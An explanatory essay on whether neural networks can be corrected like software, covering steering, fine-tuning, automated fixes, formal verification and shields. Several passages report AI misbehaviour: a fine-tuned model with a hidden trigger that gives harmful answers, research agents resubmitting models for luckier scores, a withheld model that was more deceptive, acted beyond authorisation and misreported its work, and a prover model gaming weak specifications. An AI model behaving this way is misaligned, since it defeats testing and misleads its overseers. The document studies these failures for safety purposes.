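Another approach, called steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the network runs. To make replies more polite, an engineer can run the model on polite and rude texts, record the activations h at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average h for polite texts - average h for rude texts

The software then adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer whenever the model runs:

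new h = h + α·v

Suppose the layer has two units, whose average activations are (0.9, 0.4) for polite texts and (0.1, 0.6) for rude ones. Then v, the difference between these averages, is (0.8, -0.2). With α = 0.5, adding αv changes the activations from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.4). An engineer can also use a pattern found by a sparse autoencoder as v.

Steering is easy to undo, since setting α to 0 restores the original behaviour exactly. But v contains every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the polite texts were also longer, the vector may make replies longer too, and a reviewer won't notice this by looking at the vector's thousands of numbers. The strength α is also hard to choose, because a small value may have no visible effect and a large one can push the activations so far from their usual range that the model writes nonsense.

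Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared steering with its alternatives in AxBench (2025), using two small Gemma models from 2024. Each method had to make a model include a given concept in its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a model couldn't score well by mentioning the concept in every sentence and ignoring the instruction.

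AxBench compares methods for adding a concept to a model's output. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Steering with patterns from sparse autoencoders did much worse. A new method that learned its steering vectors from labelled examples came closer to prompting. However, adding a concept is not the same as removing a fault, and larger models may respond differently.

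A prompt is easy to review because it is written in English. If a model keeps giving medical doses in the wrong units, its developer can add "Always give doses in milligrams" to the system prompt. But the developer can't be sure that the model will still follow this instruction when the rest of the context is long or a user asks for something else.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Developers usually correct a language model by fine-tuning it. They collect examples of the behaviour they want, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make that behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning resembles the engineer's blind correction of the exclusive-or network, but with many more weights and examples.

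In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a network on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without disclosing the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, philosophy or personal advice. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and gave harmful advice to people who asked ordinary questions. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original model almost never did.

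Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So training on flawed code wasn't enough to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from the original examples, perhaps that it was playing an assistant who harms people.

The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model also gave harmful answers to other questions, but only when the trigger was present. A developer who tested this model without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

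The experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that a developer can't predict the limits of a change from the subject of the training examples. In a program, editing the function that writes files wouldn't change the one that gives marriage advice, unless one used the other. Betley and colleagues trained on bad behaviour, however, so their experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning on good behaviour has equally bad effects, and the eight questions weren't a random sample.

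### Letting AI systems write the fix

Developers who can't predict the side effects of fine-tuning can try many fixes and test for side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems do this. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one of ten faults in a small open model. The faults included agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), obeying instructions hidden in a document, and making claims that contradicted information the model had.

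An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and received scores on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score - old score) / (perfect score - old score)

A rise from 40% to 70% would therefore count as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 0.9 on one test and 0.1 on another would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a method that failed to improve one of the tests would get 0. Using the geometric mean rewards methods that change the behaviour in general rather than the answers to one test.

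The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test the agents never had access to, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The corrected models also behaved better in almost every comparison when an AI auditor tried to provoke the fault in conversations of up to five turns. The improvement didn't carry over this way when the agents worked with only one test.

Correcting a network can reduce a fault without removing it. In the comparisons for which Chen and colleagues report exact figures for sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. If a patch to a payroll program fixed only 29% of the wrong payslips, the programmer would keep looking for the bug.

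To detect side effects, the researchers tested each corrected model on mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's. This rule misses small losses. On a 1,000-question test, for example, a fall from 70% to 68% would pass. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities the tests didn't measure. They also didn't check whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

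Fixing one fault can also make another worse. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. The system rejected any fix that significantly worsened one of the ten, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many scores on the same audit that the system was optimizing for.

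People can review these fixes only in part. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, data and reasons, and another AI system checked that the code matched. People can read the paper and the training code, but they can't read the resulting change to billions of weights the way they can read a software patch. They have to rely on tests for everything else.

The tests also have to be hard for the agents to cheat. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. They say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a system that did might have cheated undetected more often.

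### Software patches break things too

Patches to ordinary programs often have side effects too. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company had tested parts of the update. People around the world lost access to flights, hospital systems and bank accounts.

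However, the company could soon say what had gone wrong. The update referred to 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, so the program tried to read a value that wasn't there. Engineers could locate the error in the code, explain why the earlier tests had missed it, and add a check on the number of values.

Tests help programmers find the code that causes a fault. A programmer can test `is_safe_path` alone, so a failure points to that function or something it uses. If a fault appeared somewhere in the last 1,000 changes, she can test the version halfway through, discard the half that can't contain the cause, and repeat. After about ten tests, she will have found the change responsible and can read it.

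Engineers can do part of this with networks. If they saved copies of a model during training, they can find when a fault appeared and look at the training examples from that period. They can also undo parts of a change to the weights, but this may not isolate the cause. In the blind correction of the exclusive-or network, restoring one of the two weights gives 0.2 for (1, 1), and restoring the other gives 0.8. The correction is spread over both weights, and in a language model a correction may be spread over billions.

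A program's structure also limits what a developer needs to retest after a patch. If a patch changes one function and doesn't affect shared data, code that never uses the function should behave as before. In an ordinary language model, nearly every reply uses nearly every layer, so a developer who changes one layer has no similar reason to skip any tests.

### The argument from full access

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic about control in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They compare AI systems with people, whom parents and governments influence quite successfully with crude methods such as rewards and role models. Developers can read and change every weight in a network, whereas nobody can read or adjust the connections in a child's brain. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each weight to make a behaviour more or less likely.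 Developers can also repeat an experiment on identical copies of a system that has no memory of the previous attempt. Belrose and Pope conclude that AI will be much easier to control than people, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Their argument doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network. Gradient descent lowers the loss whether or not the developer knows what any weight is for, as it did for the ten faults that Chen and colleagues worked on. Access to the weights is therefore an advantage even without an explanation of them, so pointing out that interpretability research is slow is not a sufficient reply.

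In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that developers have this access and that it makes networks very different from brains. But he thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model wrote "apple" rather than "banana". By contrast, if the Linux kernel reliably does something odd, the people who work on its code can often explain it within minutes. Byrnes suggests that people stop arguing about whether networks are "black boxes" or "white boxes", because developers do have this access and networks are still hard to explain, and neither fact is enough to justify optimism or pessimism.

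Belrose and Pope argue that networks are easier to control than people. Networks could still be harder to control than programs, so a programmer can infer little from this argument about whether she can patch a network as she would patch payroll software.

Developers with access to gradients must still specify what they want. The loss usually covers only particular examples, and many different settings of the weights fit them equally well. Setting the exclusive-or network's last two weights to 1.4 and -1.8 gives exactly the right answer for (1, 1), and so does the proper patch, so the engineer can't use the gradient for that one example to choose between them.

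Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Belrose and Pope argue that jailbreaks don't show that AI is hard to control, since a jailbreak is itself a way for a person to control a model. That is true for the user, but the developer wanted the model to refuse whatever anyone typed, and that correction failed. A software company would likewise consider a security patch to have failed if an intruder could get past it by rephrasing a request.

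Byrnes also objects that much of the essay relies on repeatable experiments, which are less informative about a system that keeps learning during use, because its weights have changed since the test. Testers could let such a system learn in many different environments before they examine it, but they would be testing a sample of what it might become, not the system they will deploy. With a fixed-weight network, developers can at least be sure that the weights they corrected and tested are the ones people will use.

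### A fault that OpenAI answered by withholding the model

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's tests had shown the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to do more than people had authorised without asking them first. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, didn't identify.

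The new model was better in another respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports an improvement in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off, and it is easy to see how one could arise. Training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks may also reward it for continuing when it should have stopped to ask. In a program, persistence and permission could be separate lines:

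```
while not finished and attempts < 50:
    if not authorised(next_step):
        ask_user()
    else:
        do(next_step)
        attempts = attempts + 1
```

A programmer could raise the limit from 50 to 500 without changing the permission check, though writing an `authorised` function that gives the right answer for every step would be much harder. No one knows of one place in the weights of a model like Astra that sets such a limit and a separate place that checks permission.

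The case shows that testing worked, since OpenAI found the fault before customers did. It is weaker evidence that the fault was hard to correct, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it tried, and companies also postpone ordinary software when they find a serious bug close to release. But none of these reports mentions a small correction that would have let the company keep the October date.

OpenAI later released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the new model was easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. The model also showed more signs of recognising when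 it was being tested, which makes a good test result weaker evidence that a correction will hold in ordinary use.

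## Can readable code around a network supply the missing guarantees?

Developers who can't be sure they have corrected a network can still limit what its outputs do by putting ordinary code between the network and the outside world. They can prove properties of that code, and these guarantees don't depend on anyone understanding the network's weights.

### Replacing unsafe actions

A shield is code that checks each action a network proposes and replaces any unsafe ones. Suppose a network drives a trolley along a warehouse track. The trolley is d metres from the end of the track and is moving at v metres per second. Every second, the network chooses a new speed, which can be 1 lower, the same, or 1 higher, but never below 0. The trolley then moves that many metres.

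It isn't enough to check that the trolley will still be on the track after its next move. If d is 10 and v is 4, speeding up to 5 leaves 5 metres of track. But even if the trolley then brakes as hard as it can, it will travel another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres. The shield therefore has to leave room for braking:

```
p = network(camera, d, v)
if p*(p + 1)/2 <= d:
    v = p
else:
    v = max(v - 1, 0)
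d = d - v
```

The expression p(p + 1)/2 is the distance the trolley covers if it moves at speed p now and brakes in every later second. For p = 5, this distance is 15, which is more than 10, so the shield slows the trolley to 3 instead.

Suppose the trolley starts with enough room to brake, meaning v(v - 1)/2 is at most d. If the check passes, the trolley moves p metres and has at least p(p + 1)/2 - p = p(p - 1)/2 metres left, which is again enough room to brake. If the check fails, the trolley brakes, which it has room to do. In both cases, it never runs off the end.

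This proof makes no assumption about how the network chooses p, so it holds for any weights. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes how researchers automate such proofs for controllers that combine a network with short symbolic rules. They replace the network with an arbitrary choice and verify that the program is safe whatever the choice is. The method therefore works even when the network is far too large for verifiers that analyze weights directly.

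The proof assumes that the sensor measures d correctly and that the brakes always reduce the speed by 1, which they may not do on a wet floor. It guarantees only that the trolley stays on the track, so a network that always chose the lowest speed would pass every check but never deliver anything.

### Permitting only certain tokens

Constrained decoding does something similar for text. A developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are allowed. Before choosing each token, the code sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to 0 and rescales the rest. The text always fits the grammar unless the software cuts it off too early. If an agent acts by writing commands, a grammar without a `delete` command also stops it from using that command to delete anything.

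Suppose a bank's software accepts only `{"approved": true}` or `{"approved": false}`. After the colon, the network gives a probability of 0.90 to "unclear", 0.06 to `true` and 0.04 to `false`. The code removes "unclear" and divides the other two by their total, so `true` gets 0.6 and `false` gets 0.4. The bank receives a valid decision, with no sign that the most probable answer was "unclear". Its developers could fix this by allowing "unclear" as a third value.

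The restriction can also favour the wrong permitted answer. Suppose the grammar allows only "New Delhi" and "Paris". The network gives "New" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and after "New" it gives "York" 0.99 and "Delhi" 0.01. Without the grammar, "Paris" is about 11 times as probable as "New Delhi" (0.1 against 0.009). With it, the code outputs "New Delhi" 90% of the time, because it still picks "New" 90% of the time and the grammar then allows only "Delhi".

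### Writing a proof along with the program

A grammar can ensure that a program has valid syntax, but not that it works. To check that it works, developers can have a language model write the program together with a proof that it meets a specification. A checker, itself an ordinary program, accepts the proof only if every step is valid. The model may need many attempts to find a proof, but checking one is mechanical, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's reliability.

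Here is an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
method Total(n: int) returns (t: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures t == n*(n + 1)/2
{
  t := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant t == i*(i + 1)/2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    t := t + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The `invariant` lines are the part of the proof that the model has to supply, and they state what is true before and after every pass through the loop. At the start, i and t are both 0, so the second invariant holds. Each pass adds i + 1 to t, which changes i(i + 1)/2 into (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the invariant still holds. The loop ends when i equals n, and t is then n(n + 1)/2. If the model had written `i < n - 1` as the loop condition, the last step of the proof would fail and Dafny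 would reject the program.

Now suppose that somebody had written only `ensures t >= 0`. The whole body could then be:

```
  t := 0;
```

Dafny would accept this, because 0 is not negative. The proof would be valid and the program useless.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, ran into this problem while training a small Qwen model to write Dafny. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. On tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then looked at the answers to five tasks. For one, a packing puzzle, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. For another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That second program is correct and usable, but it doesn't show that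 the model can solve the problem.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications in a wider set of 2,334 tasks, and kept 1,149. In a new training run on the remaining tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, so the difference from the earlier results doesn't measure how much of the earlier success came from weak specifications.

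### How often models find the proof

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications in three languages and allowed about five attempts at each task. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the languages more fairly by using the same 77 classical algorithms in all three.

| Language | Best single model, Bursuc and colleagues | At least one of nine models, Bursuc and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
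|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% | 40% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% | 8% |

Dafny finds most routine steps of a proof automatically. In Verus, which adds proofs to the programming language Rust, proofs must also cover details such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them. In Lean, the model has to construct the proof explicitly. Bursuc and colleagues suspect another reason the models do worse in Lean is that their Lean training was mostly on mathematics.

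These figures go out of date quickly. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% the following year.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested specification, code and proof writing separately on 1,006 programming-competition problems in Verus. From a description in English, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 97.5% of the time but a correct specification only 57.2% of the time. Given correct code and a correct specification, it found a proof 13.8% of the time. It got all three right for 6.8% of the problems. These figures come from single attempts, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 had a valid proof for 14.5% after one round of repair using the verifier's error messages, and for 48.5% after ten.

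### Proving the wrong thing

Making more attempts at a proof helps because the checker can verify each one. No such checker exists for the specification, because it would have to compare a formula with what somebody wanted.

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, measured the effect by having four models write their own specifications for 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. On average, 71.0% of the programs passed the verifier, but only 44.1% passed with a specification that covered everything the task required. More than a third of the verified programs therefore had a specification that fell short. (The true share may be somewhat lower, because the automatic scoring gave no credit for specifications it couldn't interpret.)

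Repairing the code doesn't solve the problem of incomplete specifications. When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote C programs, repair using the verifier's messages raised the number verified from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. Stronger specifications can also make proofs harder. A method that made Kimi K2.7's Rust specifications more complete reduced the number of verified programs from 91 to 60.

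*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports several kinds of error in specifications that models write. Some specifications reject correct outputs. Others accept wrong ones, such as two numbers with a common factor greater than 1 when the problem forbids that.

People also make mistakes in specifications. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Xie and colleagues had experts review every specification, then turned most of the specifications into programs and ran them on thousands of deliberately wrong answers, which exposed 60 incomplete specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 and -1 if the number is absent, but its specification also accepted -9 and -8. So even though a proof covers every input, confidence in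 the specification still comes partly from tests.

### Faults outside the proof

According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean on its own. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI proved a theorem that amounts to this:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem alone does not guarantee compression, because it would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged. The tests help to rule out this case.

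*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer removed the theorems and had a Claude agent attack the code. In over 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified part, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads ZIP file headers, where a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

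The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 - 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program can then write far beyond the 23 bytes reserved. The proof assumed that the runtime was correct, much as the seL4 proof assumed correct hardware.

The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Anthropic had announced a real proof, but it is 13 million lines long and nobody is going to read it all, so people have to rely on the checker. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, is small, and others have written independent versions in several languages. Running a proof through more than one kernel protects against an error in any one of them,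 but not against a theorem that states the wrong thing.

### Programs with learned parts

A neurosymbolic program mixes code and learned components more closely. Chaudhuri gives an example that researchers learned from recordings of laboratory mice. In words, it is:

```
if the mice are close together:             "sniff"
elif their accelerations differ only a bit: "sniff"
else:                                       "not a sniff"
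```

The program was right 87% of the time, compared with 89% for a recurrent network. The whole program is readable, although the word "close" is a person's summary of fitted numbers such as 0.0217 and -0.2785.

Other neurosymbolic programs call networks as if they were ordinary functions:

```
total = read_digit(photo1) + read_digit(photo2)
```

If the photos show 7 and 5 but the total is 6, an engineer can print both readings and find that `read_digit` read the 7 as a 1. The readable line lets the engineer see how the misreading led to the wrong total and which component to retrain, but not why the network misread the photo or which other sevens it will misread.

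In a method called PROPEL, the action is the sum of a readable rule's output and a network's, so how much the rule explains depends on how much the code lets the network add. If the rule turns a car 3 degrees left and the network adds 8 degrees right, the car turns 5 degrees right, and someone who had read only the rule would predict the wrong direction. But if the code limits the network's share to 1 degree either way, that person could predict every action to within 1 degree.

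### Proofs about the physical world

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using proofs about machines as well as programs to make AI safe. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework that requires a world model, which describes how a system's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model or keeps the risk below a stated limit. The British research agency ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

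The trolley is a tiny example. Its world model is the line `d = d - v`, its specification is that d never falls below 0, and its proof is the argument about braking distances. The proposals are far more ambitious and include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that people can prove things about symbols but not about the world. He pointed out that engineers had verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

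He thought nobody could build a good enough model of the threats that matter most. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating years of activity in a human body's roughly 36 trillion cells, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of activity in a single very simple cell. Nobody could supply the starting data either, since mapping about a millionth of one brain had produced 1.4 petabytes. Even with a perfect proof about a synthesiser, a buyer would still have to confirm that their machine matched the one in the proof.

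Omohundro agreed with most of these points but, like Melo and colleagues, wanted people to design systems for provable safety instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and engineers already have formal models and design rules for safe machines. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof of its safety, and a trusted checker could accept or reject the proof with little computation.

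Others in the discussion doubted that knowing the basic laws helps much, because engineers use different approximations for each kind of problem and often take them from experiments. But one commenter thought Dickson had made the task harder than it was, because a synthesiser doesn't need a model of the human body if its specification only forbids certain pathogens.

That narrower aim is much more realistic. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the software only has to compare strings of letters, and people can prove that it does so correctly. But the guarantee covers only the listed sequences, so a harmful sequence that nobody has listed would pass.

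Specifications can be just as hard to write when no biology is involved. Another commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe bugs that nobody has found.

Events since 2024 support part of each side's case. Omohundro expected AI systems to become good at writing proofs, and the zlib conversion suggests that he was right. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain the obstacles. Qian and colleagues' results fit his expectation about specification, even on small tasks that did not involve the physical world.

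### What the code leaves to the network

Readable code can enforce a format, a set of permitted actions, and functional correctness wherever somebody can write an adequate specification. It can't supply judgement, truthfulness or a good choice of goal.

Suppose a language model handles refunds for an online shop. A grammar restricts its decisions to `refund(order, amount)` or `refuse(order)`. A shield checks that the order exists, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the day's refunds stay within £2,000. A verified function calculates the tax. If this code is correct and the model has no other way to pay out money, no customer can get the model to exceed the daily limit, whatever its weights are.

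But the code can't verify that a vase arrived broken. The shop could require a photograph, but the network would have to judge it. The network could refund every fraudulent claim and refuse every honest one, and still pass every check in the code.

The code can also check that a sentence the model quotes from the shop's refund policy appears there, but not whether that sentence justifies the refusal or whether the rest of the message is true.

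The surrounding code also doesn't determine what the network is optimised for. If training has rewarded the model for pleasing customers, it might give £40 to everyone who complains. The code would permit every payment, and after 50 of them the shop would have lost £2,000. Lowering the daily limit to £200 would reduce the damage, but the sixth honest customer to ask for £40 back that day would get nothing.
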